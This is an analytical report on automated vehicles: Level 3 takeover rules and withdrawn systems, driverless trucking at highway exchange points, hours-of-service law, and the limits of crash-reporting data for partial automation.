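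Continuing at a very low speed is little safer than stopping, because to a driver approaching at 130 km/h, a car doing 10 km/h is almost as dangerous as a stationary one. Driving on at a moderate speed to the next exit or lay-by would be much better if the car can still drive safely, which depends on why it requested a takeover. A sleeping driver doesn't impair the car's sensors, while heavy rain or a broken camera may make every further kilometre risky. The regulation requires the manoeuvre to end in a standstill but doesn't limit the time before it begins, so a manufacturer could design the car to use that time to look for a better place to stop.

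According to DoNews' *通用汽车2028年推高速自动驾驶，坚持多传感器融合*, a machine-generated news item from October 2026, General Motors (GM) plans an eyes-off system that will give drivers about ten minutes' notice to take over, then leave the highway and park if they don't respond. This would largely prevent blocked lanes when the takeover is planned, but a sudden failure could still force the car to stop where it is.

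### Four Level 3 systems and what became of them

Carmakers have been trying to sell Level 3 driving for almost a decade, but none of the four best-known systems appears to be available in a new car at the end of 2026.

| System | Availability | Top speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi Traffic Jam Pilot | Announced in 2017, never activated for customers | 60 km/h | Abandoned in 2020 |
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | 100 cars for lease in Japan from 2021 | 50 km/h | Production of the car has ended |
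| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Germany from 2022, California and Nevada from 2023 | 60 km/h, later 95; 40 mph in the US | Dropped in 2026 |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany from 2024 | 60 km/h | Dropped in 2026 |

Audi built its system for the A8 saloon before international rules existed for approving it. Audi abandoned the system in spring 2020, a few weeks before the UN forum adopted Regulation 157. Honda's Legend, approved under Japanese law, became the first Level 3 car that customers could drive.

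BMW dropped its system because it had limited benefit for customers and too little demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. The option cost €6,000 and let drivers look away only on suitable motorways at up to 60 km/h. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable. S&P Global says regular deactivations also disappointed customers. Each deactivation required the driver to take over again, so a narrow operating domain made the system more annoying as well as less useful.

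Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that it had reassessed US regulation, which requires approval state by state, and the system's value to customers. The system's replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, covers far more roads but requires constant supervision. Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, describes the withdrawal as temporary. The company is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, the maximum under the UN regulation. It says the main addition its newer cars need is duplicate steering, braking and power systems, so that the car can still stop safely if one fails.

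### China's permits and the American plans for 2028

In December 2025 China's industry ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 electric cars, one from Changan and one from Arcfox, for trials on selected roads in Chongqing and Beijing. *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (AI透视镜, 2026), a machine-written summary, reports speed limits of 50 km/h in congestion for the Changan and 80 km/h for the Arcfox. According to the same summary, designated companies operate the cars, and individuals can't buy them but can ride in them as taxis. The trials may therefore provide little evidence about how ordinary owners respond to takeover requests.

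Other manufacturers have permits only to test. Volkswagen announced on 26 October 2026 that it had begun Level 3 tests on public roads in Hefei and wants the technology ready by 2027 (Xinhua, *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China*, 2026). BYD has a permit for tests at up to 120 km/h and has put several cars on the road (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026). Stopping from that speed at 4 m/s² takes 139 metres, compared with 24 metres for the approved Changan at its speed limit.

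China has also written a binding standard, GB 44721-2026, for cars and freight vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary standard. It covers the driving task, communication with the user, safety assurance and remote assistance, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

In the United States, GM plans to introduce eyes-off highway driving in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large electric SUV (GM, 2025). Turquoise lights on the dashboard and mirrors will show when the system is driving. The lights should help reduce confusion between modes, which affects many supervised systems, particularly because GM already sells a hands-free system that requires the driver to watch the road. According to Jennings (2026), in *GM Plans to Bring Eyes-Off Driving to the Escalade IQ in 2028*, the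 new system will have duplicate controls and combine cameras and radar with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its use will depend on each state's law.

GM is also studying drivers in a simulator near Detroit, where hundreds of volunteers have sat in real cars surrounded by a projected road while researchers recorded their eye movements, sweating and signs of stress (St. John and Householder, 2026, *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'*). After the Cadillac, GM intends to offer the system on petrol-powered SUVs and pickups and then on crossovers, but it has set no date (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Ford is also aiming for a 2028 launch, on its new range of lower-cost electric vehicles. An analyst quoted by St. John and Householder expects several other companies to launch highway-speed systems around the same time.

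### New UN rules for automated driving

Regulation 157 covers one type of system on one type of road. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted broader rules for automated driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The rules consist of a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a global technical regulation that countries with other legal systems can write into national law. The United States and China, which don't apply Regulation 157, can adopt the global technical regulation.

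The global text requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor them after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers must also prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system can perform the entire driving task safely. This approach can cover systems and roads that Regulation 157 doesn't, but it depends more on authorities' ability to judge a manufacturer's evidence. A safety case may run to thousands of pages, which makes it harder to check than whether a car waits ten seconds before stopping.

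The regulation for approving vehicles, provisionally number 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July 2026. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It will cover buses and trucks as well as cars.

Regulation 157 will probably remain in use alongside the new rules, because a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt only lane-keeping systems already approved under the new regulation. The International Automobile Federation (FIA) welcomed the new rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the beginning of a regulatory framework and warned against treating them as definitive proof that the technology works.

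### Whether to skip Level 3

The best-known argument against sharing highway driving between car and driver comes from Google. In 2012 it lent automated cars for commuting to employees outside the project, who had promised to watch the road at all times and knew that cameras were recording them. Google later described one employee turning round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. The company gave up on shared highway driving and concentrated on developing cars that need no driver, a project that became Waymo. Ford and Volvo also decided during the 2010s to skip Level 3, though Ford has since reversed that decision.

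Google's employees, however, were required to supervise the car as a Level 2 driver must, and their behaviour is strong evidence that people do this badly. A Level 3 car would have allowed some of what they did, such as using a phone. The trial is relevant to Level 3 because it showed how quickly people stop being ready to drive. Someone searching the back seat would also have been slow to respond to a takeover request.

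Defenders of Level 3 argue that it removes supervision, the duty people perform worst. The Swedish test-track experiments support this argument, because drivers who could look away but got an early takeover request did better than drivers who were supposed to be supervising. The comparison applies only if the car recognises the problem and requests a takeover in time.

A silent failure is worse at Level 3 than at Level 2, because the driver doesn't have to be watching. If supervising drivers miss 20% of a Level 2 system's failures, a Level 3 system whose driver catches none must fail silently no more than a fifth as often to be equally safe. If they miss half, it must fail silently no more than half as often. Level 3 is therefore easier to justify when drivers supervise poorly. But this depends on how reliably the car detects hazards, and a driver's willingness to answer takeover requests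 can't make up for poor detection.

Data from actual use can't yet settle the question. There appear to be no public counts of unanswered requests or minimal risk manoeuvres for any of the four abandoned systems. Serious crashes are also too rare for small fleets to provide much evidence. If ordinary traffic causes about one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than ordinary traffic. Five thousand cars that each covered 3,000 miles a year with the system on would take 20 years to drive that far.

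Unanswered takeover requests are far more common than deaths, and the cars already record them. Regulation 157 requires each car to store the time and cause of every takeover request and the start of every minimal risk manoeuvre. An April 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car. That authority would have to share the reports with other authorities within 14 days, but the proposal would not make records of routine takeovers public.

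The commercial argument is also unresolved. Zheng Yali of SAE-China, a society of automotive engineers, calls Level 3 the necessary route to selling automated cars on a large scale, according to Gasgoo's *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles* (2026). In Europe, the limits that made Level 3 easier to defend on safety grounds also made it hard to sell. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that the narrow operating domain and high price kept BMW's system a novelty, and that the problem of handing control back was "managed rather than solved". Raising the system's maximum speed would make it more attractive to buyers but would also make each stop in a live lane more dangerous, and experience from traffic jams provides little evidence about that danger.

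The carmakers that withdrew Level 3 have mostly replaced it with Level 2. On the iX3, BMW charges €1,450 for a package that includes hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h. The package costs less than a quarter as much as BMW's Level 3 option, and its hands-free driving works at more than twice the speed. For most private buyers, skipping Level 3 has meant paying less for a system that requires them to watch the road, which Google's employees could not keep doing on their commutes.

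## Trucks: handing over at exchange points

When a truck drives itself only on the highway, a person has to take over its load at some point, but the handover can happen while the truck is parked. Developers therefore build Level 4 systems for the highway leg and leave the local driving at each end to people. Drivers pick up or drop off the truck or its trailer at an exchange point, a yard near the highway, where a driver can take ten minutes to get ready and delay the freight without causing a crash.

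### Why the trip splits

Exchange points make the most sense on long routes, where a load spends most of its time on highways, the roads that are easiest to automate. Suppose a 600-mile trip includes 25 miles of local driving at each end, at an average of 25 mph, and the truck averages 60 mph on the highway. The highway leg takes 9.2 hours and the local driving takes 2. If each exchange also takes half an hour of someone's time, automating the highway leg cuts the human work by 73%, from 11.2 hours to 3. On a 219-mile trip with the same local driving, the human work falls only from 4.8 hours to 3, and the load arrives an hour later than with one driver.

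Kodiak AI, a Californian developer of automated trucks, chose what it calls "structured highway driving" over city driving from the start. It also said that freight is less demanding than passengers, because goods such as paper towels can be jostled a bit, according to FreightWaves' *Kodiak Robotics details safety profile of self-driving technology*.

Limits on driving hours add to the attraction. A US truck driver may drive for at most 11 hours before taking 10 hours off. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes a lane of more than 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. At 60 mph, 1,000 miles takes 16.7 hours of driving, and one person would need about 27 hours, including the 10-hour rest and a compulsory half-hour break. Two drivers who take turns can already keep a truck moving almost continuously, but the carrier has to pay both.

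### One load from warehouse to warehouse

The following table shows a typical division of responsibility for a trailer of furniture going from a warehouse near Fort Worth to another near Phoenix, with an exchange point at each end. Contracts differ.

| Step | Who is responsible | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collection and loading | The warehouse loads; the local driver checks what is visible | An unsecured load, or a wrong weight in the paperwork |
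| Local drive | Local driver | A kerb damages a tyre |
| Arrival at the exchange point | Local driver, until yard staff accept the trailer | Nobody reports the damage |
| Trailer swap | Yard staff | The trailer does not lock to the automated tractor |
| Inspection and sensor check | An inspector working for the truck's operator | A missed brake defect, or a dirty or misaligned sensor |
| Launch | The operator's dispatcher | Someone is still close to the truck |
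| Highway leg | Automated system, with remote staff | The load shifts, a tyre fails or the road is closed |
| Arrival | Automated system, until it is parked and switched off | The truck moves as someone walks up to it |
| Human takeover | Second local driver | The driver assumes that somebody else has checked the trailer |
| Final drive and unloading | Local driver, then the receiving warehouse | Cargo that shifted on the way falls when the doors open |

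The load is a weak point because the people who secure it don't travel with it. US rules normally require a driver to check the cargo within the first 50 miles, and again after every 150 miles or three hours, whichever comes first, which nobody can do on a truck with an empty cab. The rules exempt a sealed trailer that the driver has orders not to open, so driverless trucks are much better suited to hauling boxed goods in closed trailers than steel coils or timber on open flatbeds. But the exemption doesn't make a badly packed trailer safer, and a human driver might feel the load move in a bend.

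At the swap, steel jaws on the tractor have to close round a pin under the trailer. If they close only partly, the trailer can stay attached across the yard and come off at highway speed. Yard staff check the coupling by looking underneath with a torch, then pulling the tractor gently against the trailer's brakes. They also connect the air lines for the brakes and the cable for the lights. An automated tractor with well-maintained sensors may still be pulling an old trailer with worn tyres, which the tractor's self-checks may not reveal.

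The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of North American truck inspectors, has written an inspection procedure for automated trucks. Someone who has completed a 40-hour course inspects the truck in the yard before dispatch, and the truck can then signal to roadside officers that it has passed. This inspection matters more than it would for a truck with a human driver, who would have several chances to notice a defect at fuel stops.

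Who employs the inspector depends on the contract. According to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), Aurora, the other leading US developer, sells its service in two ways. In one, Aurora holds the operating authority, controls the trucks and insures them. In the other, the customer buys and runs the trucks and subscribes to the driving system. Aurora plans to move customers to the subscription from 2027. Carriers will then presumably take over much of the inspection and maintenance, although their expertise is in brakes and tyres and they know little about calibrating lidar.

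The moment of transfer has to be unambiguous. In a safe procedure, the parking brake stays on while anyone is in the cab or near the wheels, and one named person has the authority to release the truck. The system then checks itself and takes control only if it passes; otherwise the truck stays where it is. On arrival, the system has to be switched off and unable to restart before anyone crawls under the trailer. A yard worker who wrongly believes that the truck is in manual mode makes much the same mistake as a driver who misreads the icons in a car, but could be hit if standing in front of the truck.

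### What parking solves and what it doesn't

A truck at 65 mph covers 291 metres in ten seconds, and needs more room to stop than a car. The US brake standard requires most loaded tractors to stop from 60 mph within 76 metres, while a car braking hard at 7 m/s² needs about 51. Handing control to an inattentive driver on the move would therefore be harder in a truck. At an exchange point, the new driver has practically unlimited time to take over, so even the slowest driver is no more dangerous than the quickest. The new driver can also walk round the vehicle and adjust the seat and mirrors before it moves.

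Several kinds of trouble can still stop a truck before it reaches the exchange point.

- **Breakdown.** The truck carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, preferably on the shoulder, and then someone has to protect it. US rules give a driver ten minutes to set out warning triangles, which an empty truck can't do. In October 2025 the federal truck regulator gave Aurora a temporary waiver to use flashing beacons on the cab instead.
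- **Police stop.** The system must recognise that an officer wants this particular truck to pull over. The officer then needs a way to reach the operator, see the documents and be sure that the truck won't drive off. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires operators to have a plan for dealing with police and firefighters.
- **Closed road.** A diversion may lead through a town outside the operating domain. The truck then has to wait, park somewhere safe or get help.

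Remote assistance covers some of these cases. A person in a control centre looks through the truck's cameras and answers a question or approves a route. They usually don't steer, because a delayed or lost connection would make that dangerous. When a US senator questioned companies about remote assistance, Aurora replied that it has discussed the practice publicly since 2019.

When advice isn't enough, someone has to drive to the truck. On Aurora's 600-mile lane from Fort Worth to El Paso, a truck that stops halfway is 300 miles from either end, or five hours at 60 mph. Operators can shorten the wait by placing drivers and mechanics along the route, but each one adds to the cost that automation was meant to remove. If the shoulder is narrow, the truck is also an obstacle to traffic while it waits.

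### Three ways to use an automated truck

| Arrangement | On the highway leg | At the local ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver stays aboard | The driver rests or does other work | The same person drives | The carrier still pays for the whole trip |
| Nobody aboard between exchange points | The cab is empty | Local drivers | Extra stops, and nobody there in a breakdown |
| Direct run to customers' yards | The cab is empty | The system drives | City streets and unfamiliar yards |

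A driver who stays aboard can put out warning triangles, talk to the police, check the load and drive a diversion. Keeping the driver aboard also avoids a trailer swap. This would suit a driver who owns the truck and wants to cover more miles without doing the extra driving, but it saves a carrier little unless the driver does other useful work or the law counts the highway leg as rest.

Sending the truck out with no one on board saves more labour and allows a simpler cab. 中财网's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026) reports that Kodiak's newest hardware fits a day cab, which has no bed.

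Direct runs remove the exchange points. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) describes a 219-mile lane on which Kodiak's trucks also drive the surface streets at both ends. This fits the arithmetic above, since exchange points would take up much of the saving on such a short trip. The system has to handle junctions, pedestrians and turning space for a vehicle more than 20 metres long, but only on a few streets that the company has studied beforehand. Each new customer adds another set of streets and another yard. Berthiaume's *Ikea to debut autonomous middle-mile delivery* (2026) reports that IKEA, Kodiak's first customer for the driverless version of this lane, is moving from a four-year pilot to full deployment. The trade calls freight between a company's own sites the "middle mile". A developer can learn those sites more easily than a constantly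 changing list of addresses.

### Driving soon after waking

A driver who stays aboard will want to sleep, which a Level 4 system permits. People who have just woken up think and react poorly for a while, an effect called sleep inertia. In *Effects of Sleep Inertia on Cognition* (2006), Wertz, Ronda and colleagues tested how well nine people added numbers just after eight hours of sleep and then throughout 26 hours awake. They performed worse just after waking than at any later time. The worst of the effect usually passes within about ten minutes, though traces can last up to two hours.

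Adding numbers differs from driving, but a simulator study found a similar effect. Wörle, Metz and colleagues (2020), in *Sleep in highly automated driving*, compared takeovers after sleep with takeovers by people who had stayed awake. After sleep, drivers took longer to respond and drove less well. Takeover times alone probably understate the problem, because someone can grasp the wheel promptly and remain impaired for minutes, long after even a 30-second countdown would have ended.

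An exchange point removes most of this difficulty. The truck can wake the driver 20 minutes before the exit, or about 22 miles at 65 mph, then park in the yard and wait as long as necessary, even if the driver doesn't wake up. This doesn't help with an unplanned stop at 3 a.m., when a drowsy driver may feel obliged to drive a diversion at once. A carrier could forbid driving for the first half hour after waking, but would have to accept the delay.

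### How the law counts hours in an automated cab

Hours-of-service rules limit how long people drive, so they don't limit a truck with an empty cab. They are hard to apply when someone is aboard. US rules define driving time as all time spent at the controls of a commercial vehicle in operation, so a person who sits in the driver's seat while the system steers is probably using up the 11-hour driving limit, even with nothing to do.

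Time in a sleeper berth counts as rest even when the truck is moving, because the rules allow for two drivers who take turns. A lone driver who sleeps while an automated system drives might claim the same treatment. However, the rules also count time as work if a person has to be ready for work. A driver in the berth is therefore arguably resting if they have no duties until the exchange point, but on duty if they must answer a call from the truck. Carriers would need a clear ruling before planning schedules that count this time as rest.

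European Union law is stricter. A driver may take the daily rest in a vehicle only if it has a suitable bed and is stationary, so sleep in a moving automated truck would not count toward it. The rule protects drivers from having to recover in a noisy, shaking cab, and that reason still applies when software is driving. The rule also removes much of the advantage of keeping a driver aboard on long European routes.

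### What a safety observer does

Before running trucks with an empty cab, companies may go through a stage in which someone sits in the truck but normally does not drive. They use similar names for this role, but the jobs differ. Kodiak's safety observer watches the road and can take control. Aurora had an observer on board because its partner, the truck maker Paccar, requested one. Paccar's vehicles contained prototype parts. According to Aurora, its system was responsible for all of the driving, including pulling over after a fault. Aurora therefore calls these trips driverless, although someone was in the driver's seat.

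An observer who can take control has the same monitoring job that people do badly in cars, and on Kodiak's lane it lasts around four hours. Observers are trained and paid to stay attentive, which should help. Removing the observer does reduce protection, though perhaps by less than it seems, and it also leaves nobody in the truck to put out the warning triangles.

The observer also provides evidence of how often the truck needs a human to take control. Kodiak says its trucks have been completing the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control, Heavy Duty Trucking reports. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. A hundred runs without an intervention would cover 21,900 miles, enough to conclude with 95% confidence that interventions are needed less than once in about 7,300 miles. Serious crashes are far rarer than that, so a developer also needs other evidence.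 Kodiak uses simulation and tests rare and dangerous situations on closed tracks without a driver.

Having an observer on board also makes the legal limit on driving hours relevant again. If the 11-hour limit applies to observers, a truck can't cover 1,000 miles without stopping unless they change places on the way. Aurora's long routes therefore offer their main advantage only when there is no observer in the seat.

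### Where driverless trucks run at the end of 2026

Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Six months later it had added a route from Fort Worth to El Paso and passed 100,000 driverless miles, as it told shareholders. It had ten driverless trucks in December 2025, then cut the number early in 2026 to free trucks for testing new routes. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) gives a total of 440,000 miles by June 2026. An observer was presumably aboard for most of those miles, because the trucks designed to run without one came later.

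Aurora promised in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that its second-generation hardware, on a truck made by International, would make the observer unnecessary. The company launched these trucks in July, and its supplier Roush aims to be making them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Aurora expected to have a couple of hundred trucks by then. It lost $270 million in the second quarter on revenue of $2 million, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026), so it needs many more trucks on the road.

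Aurora's financial targets imply heavy use of its trucks. It expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year at $2 or more a mile. That works out at up to 200,000 miles a year per truck, or nearly 550 miles every day. A lone human driver typically covers around 100,000 miles a year.

Kodiak already runs trucks with nobody aboard on industrial routes in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico. By the end of September 2026, 37 customer-owned trucks had completed about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work there. This is good evidence that a company can dispatch and maintain driverless trucks for almost two years. It is weaker evidence about highway driving, because the Permian trucks run at low speed and can stop in a much shorter distance.

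Kodiak planned to remove the observer from its highway trucks by the end of 2026 but had not done so at the start of December. It repeated the plan to investors in November, according to *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wallace, 2026). *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) described the company on 1 December as nearing its driverless highway debut. Its highway service for other customers, including a Dallas–Laredo route opened in October, still has a person in the cab.

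Kodiak measures its progress by the share of claims and evidence in its safety case that are materially complete. Kodiak AI (2026) put this at 84% in February, 91% in July and 93% at the end of August, and it reached 99% by the end of October. The company says it will launch only when the case is complete. The percentage counts the items that Kodiak itself judges to be finished. It doesn't measure risk, so the last 1% could contain the hardest claim.

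Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in autumn 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). Volvo had been hauling freight there for the logistics company DHL since December 2024, using Aurora's system with a safety driver aboard.

European trials have been smaller. In Sweden, Scania's automated trucks have carried its own goods and customers' freight between exchange points on the motorway from Södertälje to Jönköping. MAN drove an automated truck on a German motorway in April 2024. Both companies used safety drivers. Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021 if a person supervises them remotely, so the law there is less of an obstacle than the technology and its cost.

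In China, Pony.ai has developed a convoy in which a person drives the lead truck and automated trucks follow. This driver handles unusual situations for the whole group and is nearby if a truck breaks down. But the convoy needs several loads going the same way at the same time.

In October 2026, the US Department of Transportation set out plans to update federal rules and move automated trucks from limited deployments towards broader use (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*). The rules on warning triangles, cargo checks and driving hours are obvious candidates for updating, because they all depend on someone being in the cab.

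### How much driving could move to the highway leg

Two studies estimated the effect on drivers before any of these services existed. The sociologist Steve Viscelli, in *Driverless? Autonomous Trucks and the Future of the American Trucker* (2018), considered several ways automation might develop and thought exchange points were the most likely. He identified about 294,000 long-distance jobs at risk, including some of the best paid in the industry. He expected new local driving jobs at either end of the highway route, but warned that many could be poorly paid, as hauling containers from ports is.

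*Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States* (Mohan and Vaishnav, 2022) used a federal survey of shipments to calculate how many driving hours the exchange-point model could affect. If automated trucks worked in all weather across the country, the model could affect up to 94% of long-haul hours. If they worked only in the mostly southern states where companies were then testing, it could affect about 10%. Local driving would increase, but not by enough to replace the lost hours.

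Both sets of figures are upper limits for a mature technology, and current deployment is far below them. If Aurora reaches 200 trucks and each covers 200,000 miles a year, they will do the work of about 400 drivers, or roughly one in 700 of the jobs that Viscelli considered at risk. The 500 trucks that the carrier Hirschbach plans to add in 2027 and 2028 would do the work of up to 1,000 more. US driverless services are so far concentrated in Texas and neighbouring states, as in the cautious scenario. Weather may confine them to this region for less time than the 10% figure suggests. In late 2025 Aurora expected to finish validating driverless operation in rain and heavy wind with its January 2026 software, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*, though snow and ice are harder to handle.

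The forecasts may prove least accurate about the local driving at each end of a highway trip. Both studies assumed that people would keep this work because cities were too difficult for automated trucks, yet Kodiak's first driverless highway lane is due to include the surface streets at both ends. If more trucks skip the exchange points and drive themselves directly to customers, fewer displaced drivers will find local driving work, and more of the remaining jobs will be in yards, inspecting trailers and coupling them to driverless trucks.

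## What the crash record shows

To find out whether a supervised system makes driving safer, researchers would have to know how often the same driver, on the same road, would crash without it. The system might prevent crashes by keeping the car in its lane and at a steady distance from the car ahead, or cause them because the driver watches less carefully. To measure the net effect, researchers need a complete count of crashes, the number of miles people drove with the system on, and a comparable group of cars and drivers without it. No public US source provides all three.

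### What carmakers have to report

NHTSA's 2021 reporting order has produced the largest public collection of reports on crashes with partial automation. It applies when the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. A company must report a crash within five days of hearing about it, even if all it has received is an unverified allegation.

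The order also covers crashes in which another vehicle hits the car, if someone alleges that the car's own braking or steering contributed. Lambert's *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (2026) describes such a crash in Mesa, Arizona, where another vehicle ran into a Tesla that had stopped on a freeway.

Before June 2025, companies also had to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed. NHTSA now requires this only for Level 3 and above, so totals from before and after the change aren't comparable.

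The order gives NHTSA early warning of possible defects. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA declined to collect mileage because the programme is not meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons and because mileage would add to companies' paperwork. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates a particular system. The NTSB recommended mandatory mileage reports in 2017 and closed that recommendation this year, recording NHTSA's response as unacceptable. The current order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

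Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the three details an outsider would need most: the name or version of the system, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports on a Tesla that crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on but redacted parts of its report, and the headline can identify the system only as "Autopilot/FSD".

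### Why Tesla files most of the reports

According to the NTSB, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents with partial automation from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of the total for all carmakers. One other carmaker reported 99, another reported 60, eight reported between 10 and 31 each, and nine reported fewer than ten each.

Much of this gap comes from differences in how companies learn of crashes. Teslas send data to the company over a mobile connection (telematics), which was the source of 83% of Tesla's reports. Ford's cars also send data, but not whether an airbag has gone off. Ford learned of one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the other when the NTSB asked about it after a month.

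A rough correction is to leave out every report that began with telematics. Based on the NTSB's percentages, Tesla would then have about 415 reports and the other carmakers together about 320, which cuts Tesla's share from 85% to 56%. This probably corrects too much, because Tesla would have heard of some of those crashes anyway from owners, police or the news.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting because the company had filed many reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection.

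Even a complete count of crashes would not give a crash rate without the number of miles driven. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maker A's customers have 2,000 crashes in 4 billion miles of assisted driving and maker B's have 50 crashes in 50 million miles. Maker A has 40 times as many crashes but half the crash rate.

The same difficulty affects trends. Reports up to the end of 2025 average about 640 a year, but NHTSA now expects about 3,700 a year and says recent numbers are consistent with this. There may be more cars with these systems, owners may use them more, companies may have become better at detecting crashes, or the two agencies may count updated reports differently. The totals alone don't show whether the crash rate has risen.

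### The pedestrian death on Interstate 80

Even with video, it may be hard to tell what part the system played in a single crash. At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla travelling at about 70 mph on Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California, hit a 71-year-old man who was crossing the lanes on foot from the right shoulder. At least one more vehicle then hit him and drove on. The Tesla's 26-year-old driver stayed at the scene, gave the police his dashcam video and told them that Full Self-Driving was on.

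Barmann's *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (2026) reported the death the same morning. Two weeks later, according to IT之家's *特斯拉美国FSD再陷致命事故* (2026), the driver's statement was still the main evidence that the system was on, because the police had not published any check of the car's data. The police had not cited the driver, and the investigation remained open.

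The video shows the car braking and steering left after the man entered its path. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, credits the system with both actions, but the car's movements alone can't show whether Full Self-Driving, automatic emergency braking or the driver was responsible. It is also unclear whether a person driving by hand would have done better, because a car braking hard from 70 mph needs about 70 metres to stop, and low-beam headlights may not reveal a pedestrian from that far away.

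Drivers' statements are often the first evidence that a system was on, but drivers can wrongly say that it was on or that it was off. In another Californian case, KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that a 22-year-old who crashed into a patrol car told the authorities he had fallen asleep with his Tesla in self-driving mode. A driver may blame the software to avoid a charge, or may not know which mode was on.

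### Cars with the feature and cars without it

Insurance claims and police records don't depend on a carmaker noticing the crash. Researchers can take one model, find out from the manufacturer which cars have which features, and compare how often they crash. The main difficulty is that partial automation nearly always comes with automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes by itself. The useful comparison is therefore between cars with both and cars with only emergency braking.

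The Highway Loss Data Institute made this comparison in 2021 for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues and 2013–17 BMWs (IIHS, 2024). Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, reduced claims further. BMWs with the emergency features had 13% fewer claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding automatic steering made no significant difference.

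Insurance claims include many scrapes in car parks, where nobody uses partial automation, so they could hide a benefit on highways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore looked at police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states. She counted only crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane, which steering and distance control might prevent. She also found that the BMWs with adaptive cruise control had a better emergency braking system, so the 25% may not be due to the cruise control. For the same reason, she left BMW's rear-end crashes out of her study.

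The table below compares crash rates per mile for cars with partial automation and cars with only the matching emergency feature, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Crash type | Highways with ramps | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 26% lower (45% lower to no difference) | 43% lower (20% to 59% lower) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 25% lower (44% lower to no difference) | 31% lower (7% to 49% lower) |
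| BMW, lane departure | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

Rogues with Nissan's ProPILOT system had these crashes about a quarter less often on highways, but something else about the cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. Their advantage was at least as large on slow local roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its steering works only behind another vehicle. Headlights may be one reason, because Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good ones, and their advantage in lane-departure crashes was greatest in the dark. People who pay extra for the system may also drive more carefully or spend more of their miles on highways.

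Usage rates give another reason to doubt the 26%. Cicchino cites a study of General Motors cars in which 28% of drivers with Super Cruise never used it, while the others used it for an average of 40% of their miles on suitable highways, or roughly 29% of those miles across all drivers. If Rogue owners used ProPILOT about as much, it would have had to prevent about 90% of rear-end crashes while it was on to lower the total by 26%, which is hard to believe of a system from 2018.

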